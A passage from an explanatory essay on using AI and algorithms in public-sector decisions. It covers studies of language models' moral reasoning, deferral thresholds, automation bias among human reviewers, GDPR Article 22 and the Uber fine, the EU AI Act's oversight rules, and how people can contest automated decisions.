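On identifying features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human answers in the first experiment, which gives a 58 per cent chance that assessors would prefer its answer to a human one. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of the six, scored 0.35 below the human answers, which still gives it a 41 per cent chance.

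The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best human response to each case but took the first response from each model. An ordinary official with 20 minutes per file might do worse than those selected answers. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style could also have affected the comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that tidy cases make models look more capable than they are, but weaker evidence that models miss more than the officials they might replace.

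### Scoring the reasoning

A test can also give credit for sound reasoning regardless of its conclusion. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had 53 experts in moral philosophy write at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. The 23,018 criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, proceeds clearly, helps the person decide and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, or from -1 to -3 if it describes something the reasoning should avoid.

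The score is the share of the total weight that a response earns by meeting the good criteria and avoiding the bad ones. Suppose a response to a write-off request should mention that the applicant cannot afford to repay (3), mention the agency's delay (2) and explain how honesty bears on hardship (2), and should not advise hiding income (−3). Reasoning that did everything except mention the delay would earn 3 + 2 + 3 out of 10, or 80 per cent. A model could score well whether it favoured cancelling the debt or collecting it. To check that the criteria were neutral, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the scores did not differ significantly.

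Fourteen models then reasoned about 500 of the dilemmas, and another model marked the reasoning they wrote before answering. On average, the reasoning satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect pupils' reliance on an AI chess tutor with the risk that they would play worse in tournaments. Models' scores in mathematics and programming did not predict their scores on these dilemmas.

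Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think such results make models look worse than they are. Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts* and the study of untidy cases. Zhu and Lazar gave newer models the philosophers' task of listing what a good analysis should contain. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 68 and 71 per cent, so they often left out considerations they could produce on request.

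Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one group made, using the 100 cases with the most candidate points unique to the philosophers. Summed over 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. But many of the models' extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers more often added effects specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career, which could matter more to an applicant than general advice.

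Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44 per cent of the criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standards. After they had models rewrite those criteria in more general terms, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, since they required a particular phrasing or several points at once, but more general criteria are also easier to satisfy. On the rewritten test, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely separates a weak model from a strong one. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results concern structured dilemmas and that a model may still fail when it has to discover for itself what matters.

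### Performance and competence

Even a perfect score would not show why the model gave good answers. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may perform well without being competent, like a student who has memorised last year's exam.

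The facsimile problem is the first of three challenges in testing a model's moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Famous dilemmas and commentary on them are all over the internet, so researchers need new cases whose obvious answer is wrong.

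Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations interact and that their relevance depends on context. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, as the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026) explains with the philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors. The day of the week makes no moral difference to the lie. A good test would change both relevant and irrelevant details and see which ones affect the answer.

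The remaining challenge is pluralism, because moral norms vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law, and the same model may serve people in all of them. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures, since no single set of correct answers would apply everywhere.

They also warn that models are brittle, citing a study in which models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply. Similarly, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) cite research in which the apparent traits of language models disappeared once the researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options.

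### Which weaknesses remain

In a study published in November 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2. Each model read pairs of short descriptions of people violating values such as fairness, loyalty or care for others, and chose the worse violation in each pair. If a model really weighs these values, its choices should be transitive. For example, a model that treats cruelty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, should also treat cruelty as worse than disloyalty.

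The researchers tested five models at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the values matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. That number fell to 8 when the model had to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

Reversing the order of each pair should not have affected the results, but in 26 of 30 comparisons it changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven violations in the original order and the second least bad in the reverse order. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results were consistent at only three of the six levels.

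Averaging the choices hid the effect of order. Suppose a model picks cruelty as worse than disloyalty with probability 0.9 when cruelty comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average, 0.6, looks like a mild but steady view that cruelty is worse. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the choices, four of the five models appeared to have neat and similar rankings. An agency that checked only its overall figures could likewise miss that some applicants' results depended on which fact their file mentioned first.

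People show order effects too. The researchers measured the models' choices before any written reasoning, and a model that reasons first may answer differently. The finding shows that order effects persist in recent models' immediate answers, but it doesn't show how often they would change a reasoned decision.

Irrelevant details may also remain a problem. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

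Other reported weaknesses, such as the 2022 reversals, come mainly from older models or from the way researchers tested them. The low MoReBench scores are partly due to researchers seeing only a summary of a model's reasoning, which is often all that companies release. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for weighing considerations in its visible reasoning, yet its final answers later ranked first among the 13 models that Zhu and Lazar compared.

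Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had difficulty with untidy cases, dates from early 2025. Newer models are very good at listing the relevant considerations in a case that someone has already tidied, but that is a different task from handling an untidy one. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. An agency would need to run such tests on the model it planned to use, preferably with its own messy files.

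### Imitation or reasoning

The evidence can be read as showing that the models imitate moral reasoning. They have seen many examples of people weighing considerations, and training has rewarded answers that sound thoughtful. This reading fits the model that may have learned to name its principles without following them, and the rankings that change with the order of the options. Chiu and colleagues found that models whose written reasoning was better did not reliably give better final answers, as measured by the study's ordinary score, so the reasoning may not produce the answer. May does not think current systems are morally competent, although he says future ones might be.

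On the other reading, reliable behaviour and reasons people can check are what matter for decisions. Nobody can look inside an official's mind either, and a court reviewing a decision examines the reasons and the facts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes an approach of this kind, which assesses whether a model's justification survives critical scrutiny. If a model identifies the five-year delay and explains why it matters, an applicant in Quinlivan's position benefits whether or not the model understands unfairness as people do.

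This second view is more useful to an agency, but competence still matters. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A system that has only learned which phrases go with which verdicts may do well on familiar cases but fail on an unusual one, so someone who cares only about correct decisions still has reason to find out what the system's answers depend on.

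The agency could test this by altering old files. Removing the fact that an applicant had reported the overpayment immediately should sometimes change the decision, but moving that fact to another page should not. The agency could also remove the fact cited as the main reason in the model's explanation. If neither the decision nor the model's confidence ever changed, the stated reason probably had little to do with the result, and an applicant who disproved it would gain nothing.

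If reordering the facts changed 3 per cent of decisions, it would affect 3,000 of the agency's 100,000 applicants a year. The agency could process every request twice, with the facts in a different order, and send a reviewer the files on which the answers differed. This would catch unstable decisions, but not those in which the model overlooked the same fact both times.

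## Which cases reach a person, and what reviewers do with them

Every file sent to a reviewer takes time from other applicants. After training and meetings, which take about 50 hours each, the write-off agency's 20 reviewers have 32,000 hours a year between them, or about 19 minutes for each of the 100,000 requests. If they review only one request in ten, they have 3.2 hours for each, enough to telephone the applicant, ask for missing papers and discuss a difficult case with a colleague.

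Those 3.2 hours are possible only because 90,000 applicants get no human attention. An agency that reviews every case can tell the public that a person makes every decision, even if that person does little more than read the score. Reviewing one case in ten allows real reflection, but only for the people the agency selects, so how it selects them matters a lot.

### When to pass a case to a person

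Deferral means passing a case from the system to a person. The threshold formula compared the expected losses from granting and refusing a request. Deferral adds a third option, review, which has a loss of its own.

Suppose again that a wrong refusal costs 4 and a wrong grant costs 1. A review costs 0.3, and for the moment the reviewers never make mistakes. If p is the probability that cancelling the debt is warranted, an automatic refusal has an expected cost of 4p and an automatic grant has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system would choose the cheaper of the two, so a review is worth its cost when

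min(4p, 1 − p) > 0.3.

Both 4p and 1 − p must therefore be above 0.3, which means p must be between 0.075 and 0.7. The system refuses requests with p below 0.075, grants those with p above 0.7 and sends the rest to a person.

| p | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of granting | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Automatic refusal |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Review |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Review |
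| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.20 | Automatic grant |

The system requires 92.5 per cent confidence to refuse someone by itself, but only 70 per cent to cancel a debt, because a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong cancellation.

The formula does not limit how many cases fall between the two cut-offs. If there are 25,000, the reviewers have about 77 minutes for each. To get back to 3.2 hours, the agency could put a higher cost on each review, since it uses time that other applicants need. A cost of 0.6 would narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.4.

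Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly decided one case in ten, both among applicants who deserved to have the debt cancelled and among those who didn't, their mistakes would add 0.1 × (4p + 1 − p) to the original review cost of 0.3. Reviews would then be worthwhile only when p is between about 0.11 and 0.46. If the reviewers copied what the system would have decided, no review would be worthwhile, because each would cost 0.3 and correct nothing.

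### Unusual cases with confident scores

A model trained on waiver decisions from before Gary Quinlivan's appeal might have given him a probability of 0.03. The expected loss from refusing him would be 0.12, below the 0.3 loss assigned to a review, so the system would refuse him without anyone opening his file.

The estimate could be accurate if reviewers cancelled the debts of about three in every 100 people with records like his. But it does not reflect any doubt about whether those reviewers were right, or whether the agency's five-year delay should have counted. A score near the middle of the range shows only that the model could not clearly match a record to one past outcome. A case can be morally difficult even without this statistical uncertainty.

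Easy cases also reach reviewers. An applicant may score 0.5 because the file lacks a payslip that would settle the case. The reviewer then spends an hour on the missing document, while the system refuses someone in Quinlivan's position in a fraction of a second.

Widening the range is a poor solution. To catch a case at 0.03, the agency would have to set the cost of a review just below 0.12, and would then review everything from 0.03 to 0.88. It could instead select some cases by their facts, such as every request that has waited more than a year, but this works only for circumstances that somebody thought to list.

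Random checks can find circumstances that nobody listed. Suppose the system automatically refuses 50,000 requests a year and 2 per cent of the refusals, or 1,000, are wrong. A random sample of 500 refusals would contain about ten of the wrong ones. If three of those ten people had waited years for a reply, the agency might notice a fault it could correct for everyone. But this depends on reviewers recognising that the refusals are wrong.

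### How the set-up changes who gets a review

A language model's technical settings can determine who gets a review. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI in public services, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included worked examples and whether the model reasoned before answering. The set-ups were about equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of the questions.

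Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight set-ups. The program flagged every answer for which a probability taken from the model's output was below 0.99. It flagged 0.9 per cent of answers under one set-up and 41.0 per cent under another. At the write-off agency, those rates would mean either 900 reviews a year, with more than 35 hours for each, or 41,000 reviews, with about 47 minutes for each.

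In the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of answers, and setting those aside raised agreement with the human coders from 69.6 to 83.6 per cent. When the model reasoned step by step first, nearly every score was close to 1, even for answers that differed from the coders'. Only 0.9 per cent of answers fell below the cut-off, and setting them aside raised agreement from 68.5 to 68.7 per cent.

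The result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because when a model writes out its reasoning, the program may take the score from a point before the final answer. Yorke tested only one model on one task and did not observe any reviewers. Still, if an agency promises that a person checks uncertain cases, a change to the prompt could leave almost none of them checked.

Yorke's figures also show how much an agency could miss by reviewing only the cases where a model's answers disagree. All eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of them. In some of those 191 cases, the coders may have been wrong, or more than one label may have been reasonable. An MP's question about a women's refuge in financial trouble, for instance, could count as crime or as social welfare.

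### Whether reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias could make a review worthless even when the right case reaches the reviewer. Researchers established the effect mainly in aviation and health care. A 2012 review of medical studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. In both fields, people may also overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it.

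Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether the same thing happens in government. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

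They did not. In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the ethnic background of the person being judged, to test for "selective adherence", or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes, with no significant difference between algorithm and expert |
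| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

While the researchers were preparing the third experiment, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became a major political issue. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and officials' decisions had discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants did not favour advice that fitted a stereotype because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, and if it is right, the alertness may fade. But the third experiment also used officials instead of ordinary citizens, so the scandal may not be the reason.

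These experiments are good evidence against the claim that people trust a machine more than a human expert. They are weaker evidence that reviewers resist bad advice, because the results would be the same if people followed a mistaken algorithm and a mistaken expert equally often. A reviewer at the write-off agency usually gets a recommendation only from the system, and it matters to the applicant whether the reviewer notices its mistakes.

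A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether people correct a faulty system. The participants were 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, who made lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, although the participants' own prejudices still affected them.

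Interviews after the experiment suggested that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. Reviewers who handle one case at a time, like the clinicians who used the sepsis tool, will probably also struggle to detect discrimination, because it may show only across many decisions.

### Judges who override the score

American judges have often ignored algorithms. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the requirement changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar White defendant.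 In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that showing a judge risk scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Overriding a score helps only if the judge has useful information that the algorithm lacks. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges' overrides in bail cases with what the algorithm would have done. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The study found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information unavailable to the algorithm and reacted less strongly to striking events.

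But accuracy may be the wrong test when a judge has a different aim. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in criminal sentencing in Virginia. Young defendants had high scores because young people reoffend more often, yet judges regularly gave them lighter sentences. That leniency fits a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame, but a researcher who measures only reoffending would count it as a mistake. A judge could reply that the risk of reoffending is only one of the things that matter in a sentence.

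### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. The Joint Research Centre compared a discriminatory machine with a fair one, and the court studies covered what happened after real judges received scores. The same reviewers could trust machines no more than they trust human experts, fail to notice discrimination, and override many recommendations for bad reasons.

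The reviewers also had different jobs. A judge has a protected position, is used to making decisions and has the defendant in the courtroom. A benefits reviewer may have a daily target and a manager who asks about every departure from the recommendation. Benefits reviewers may well follow the system more often than judges do, though none of these studies compared the two. Experiments may also miss the effect of a long working day, because their participants have no backlog.

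How often reviewers agree with a system does not show whether the review is working. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 recommendations, of which 5 per cent are wrong. They correct 40 per cent of the 500 mistakes, which saves 200 people from a wrong decision. But they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which creates 285 new mistakes, so the agency makes 85 more errors than it would have made without review.

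If the same reviewers receive only difficult cases, in which 30 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, they correct 1,200 mistakes and create 210. For known kinds of error, this is a strong argument for deferral. The figures hold only if the reviewers are as good at difficult cases as at others, which an agency would have to test.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required that officials keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement.

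Green argues that human oversight policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence he reviewed suggested that people often cannot judge the quality of an algorithm's advice or decide reliably when to override it. A policy that assumes otherwise offers little protection. Yorke adds that even good reviewers depend on the procedure that determines which outputs they see.

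He also objects that an oversight rule can make things worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency that expects reviewers to catch errors may adopt a faulty system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who may have had 19 minutes and no way to see how the system produced the score.

Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

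An agency cannot fully know how its reviewers will behave before they start, but it can run a trial with closed files. Suppose the write-off agency gave its reviewers 200 old cases with wrong recommendations, mixed in among correct ones, and they caught 50. The detection rate would be 25 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. That would be enough to show that the agency should not rely on review as its main protection. However, the trial would measure only how often reviewers catch mistakes that the agency already recognises.

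Human review may be worth keeping even if reviewers perform poorly on average. The bail study found that some judges were better than the algorithm, so an agency might choose and train its reviewers more carefully. If Susienka is right that people are owed a decision that someone takes responsibility for, a reviewer who takes that responsibility has some value even without improving accuracy.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

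Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

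If the write-off agency were in the EU, its automatic refusals below 0.075 would probably need a national law to authorise them. The cases between 0.075 and 0.7 would fall outside the ban as long as the reviewers really decided them.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took the view in draft guidance of March 2025 that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. Under the draft, a signature without scrutiny does not count as human intervention. In a survey by the authority, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in.

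Sometimes one organisation calculates the score and another makes the decision. A lender in Germany refused someone credit after SCHUFA, a large credit-rating company, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

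The Court wanted to close a gap in protection that would have left people with nobody to turn to. The lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, could say it had made no decision. Under the ruling, a company cannot escape Article 22 merely by separating the calculation from the final decision.

It is hard to tell whether reviewers rely heavily on a system's score. If they agree with the system in 98 per cent of cases, they may be copying it, or the system may usually be right. Records of how long they spend on each file and whether they ask for further information would help to tell these apart, as would a trial in which some scores are deliberately wrong.

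### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority used Article 22 to impose one of the largest GDPR fines ever on Uber. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, had complained to the French regulator on behalf of Uber drivers in 2020. The complaint, which it expanded in 2021, concerned the information drivers received, transfers of their data outside the EU and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

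The Dutch data protection authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. The remaining question was whether software alone had decided to deactivate drivers' accounts.

The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had used unlawful automated decision-making. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If the software flagged suspected fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority concluded that no person had taken part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It fined the company €824,990,000.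 The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, records that 171 French drivers had complained and that Uber has ended the violations.

Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences" and that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

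Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives Uber's main arguments against both the decision and the size of the fine. The software suspended some drivers on suspicion of taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the authority. The company called the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

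Uber said in a statement to the Associated Press that the Dutch authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The company said its current safeguards include human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

Uber's defence is strongest for suspected fraud. A driver who is inflating fares may cheat several more passengers before a person reviews the case, so a short automatic suspension followed by a prompt review can be reasonable. But the driver loses income during the suspension, and a right to appeal afterwards does not mean a person made the original decision.

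A persistently low rating is less urgent, since it builds up over many trips and a person could review it before the driver loses the account. It is also harder for Uber to argue that it lacked the time, because reviewing all 126 deactivations at 3.2 hours each would have taken about 400 hours, or a quarter of one reviewer's year. If Uber did review them, its records should show this, and a court can settle the factual dispute.

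The figure of 126 covers only one year and only low ratings, so it excludes drivers the software suspended over suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, not on the number of drivers. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85 per cent of that turnover. The legal maximum is 4 per cent.

Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had issued a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

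The case was simpler than most because no human was involved in the decisions. A company could respond by hiring people to approve each deactivation with a click. This would still be unlawful under the authority's draft guidance, but an investigator would then have to find out what the reviewers did with each file.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The law behind the fine may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an organisation may use software alone to make a decision even where a person could have made it.

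The EU's member states seem to have resisted this change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that a draft compromise from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to leave out the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. In November, campaigners were still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

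### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more than having a person present. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so it could cover a system like the write-off agency's.

Designers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of the danger of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

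This answers part of Green's critique, because it accounts for reviewers' need for power and skills as well as a place in the procedure. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, though, and the Act sets no minimum time per case or proportion of errors that reviewers must catch. Yorke found a similar gap in the testing rules, which leave organisations important choices about what to measure and how good a result must be. Some flexibility is sensible, since a benefits decision takes longer to check than a road toll. But an agency could train its reviewers well, give them full authority to overrule the system and still allow them only 19 minutes per case.

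The rules were due to apply to these systems from August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and the Council gave the changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

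## How a person can challenge a decision

An agency chooses which cases its reviewers see, but someone the software refuses can still ask a person to review the decision. Suppose Mara asks the write-off agency to cancel her debt, and the model estimates a 0.13 probability that cancelling is warranted. In this simplified example, the agency cancels debts that score 0.2 or above and refuses all others, with no middle range sent to a reviewer.

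### From notice to remedy

Before Mara can challenge the decision, she has to know that the agency has refused her, that software played a part and how long she has to object. Agencies sometimes don't tell people this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites AI Now Institute reports that some American states using algorithms did not tell people about a decision at all, while others explained it badly or gave too little information about how to appeal.

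A person challenging a decision needs reasons that she can dispute. If the agency tells her "your income is $1,800 a month and your file records no serious illness", she can check both facts. She can't do that with a reason like "your circumstances do not meet our criteria". The agency can supply specific reasons only if its system records the data, the model version and the effect of each fact on the score. If the agency bought its software, it may have to ask the seller for this information.

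Mara also has to find grounds for her challenge. The agency may have the wrong data, the model may give some fact too much weight or ignore something important, or the rule itself may be unfair. Without help, many people could not tell which of these problems applied to their case.

Different grounds for a challenge require different evidence, such as a payslip or an old letter, and the agency needs a way to receive it. If an online form accepts only the facts the model uses, a person cannot use it to complain that the agency took three years to tell her about an overpayment.

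Someone then has to reconsider the decision. Running the same model on the same data would produce 0.13 again, so this step needs either corrected data or a person with the authority to decide differently. Mara also needs an answer, which people do not always get. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision about their content. Many had difficulty appealing. Platforms often gave no instructions, and some users complained that they never received a reply.

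If Mara wins, the agency should cancel the debt and return anything it has already collected. It should also correct her record, or the next automated decision may repeat the mistake. If she loses, she may be able to go to court, although Lyons and colleagues point out that cost, time and ignorance of their rights can stop people from doing so.

### Contestation and recourse

Mara is contesting the decision because she claims the agency got it wrong. Contesting a decision is different from recourse, which is what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision next time. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for one. Recourse is useful to someone who accepts the decision, and it helps people plan, but it is the wrong thing to offer someone the system has misjudged, since she should not have to change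 anything.

Organisations often provide recourse through counterfactual explanations, which describe how a decision would have differed if some of the facts had been different. Suppose the write-off model uses this formula:

estimate = 0.46 − 0.02 × (monthly income in hundreds of dollars) + 0.03 × (number of children) + 0.10 if the file records a serious illness.

Mara has one child, a recorded income of $1,800 and no recorded illness, so her estimate is 0.46 − 0.36 + 0.03, or 0.13. Several changes would have raised it to the threshold of 0.2.

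| Change to Mara's record | New estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $1,450 | 0.20 | Cancel |
| A serious illness | 0.23 | Cancel |
| Three more children | 0.22 | Cancel |
| Income of $1,700 and two more children | 0.21 | Cancel |

All four explanations are true, and all four are terrible advice. Mara could get her debt cancelled by working fewer hours and becoming poorer.

The first explanation still helps Mara contest the decision. Her employer has cut her hours and she now earns $1,400, so she can see that the agency must have an old figure. With the right income, her estimate is 0.21 and the agency should cancel the debt. But she would discover the mistake only if the agency happened to give her an explanation about income rather than one about children.

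In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. They conclude that a bank would do better to show applicants their data and ask whether it is correct. This is clearly right for simple errors in the data, and it takes little effort.

### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

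Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review of a decision from the stronger evidence needed to overturn it. Information is enough to trigger a review if it shows a serious possibility of error. They call a decision contestable if the person has information that meets this lower standard, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision.

A counterfactual can meet that standard when it concerns a feature the organisation should not have used. Huang and Grote imagine that a company rejects Kenji but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An automatic search for the smallest change might report only the missing year, but they argue that Kenji is entitled to rely on the counterfactual about race. A system that offers only recourse would never mention it, because he cannot change his race.

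Checking for such features can take many queries, because a problem may appear only when several features are changed together. For example, a woman who is not white might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Showing that a different input would have changed the decision is often only part of the case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs at companies that used personality tests. Showing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered the result and did not matter for the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

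A challenger may also accept that a pattern is generally sound but argue that it does not apply to them. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is a vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so diet is a sensible factor for the model to use. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. To use the counterfactual, he has to know how both his diet and the disease affect iron, and most people in his position would need a doctor to make the connection.

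The organisation also has an interest in which explanation it gives. A company that fears a lawsuit could tell Kenji about the missing year and keep quiet about his race. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Mara could enter an income of $1,400 and see the decision change.

The number of questions has to be limited, because somebody could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers are also expensive. If 3,000 people challenged the write-off agency each year and each got two hours of help, the 6,000 hours of work would require almost four full-time case workers. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is acceptable. It would be easiest to justify for decisions that could make someone lose their home or income, while a simple data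 check could be enough for smaller ones.

### Evidence that should change the decision

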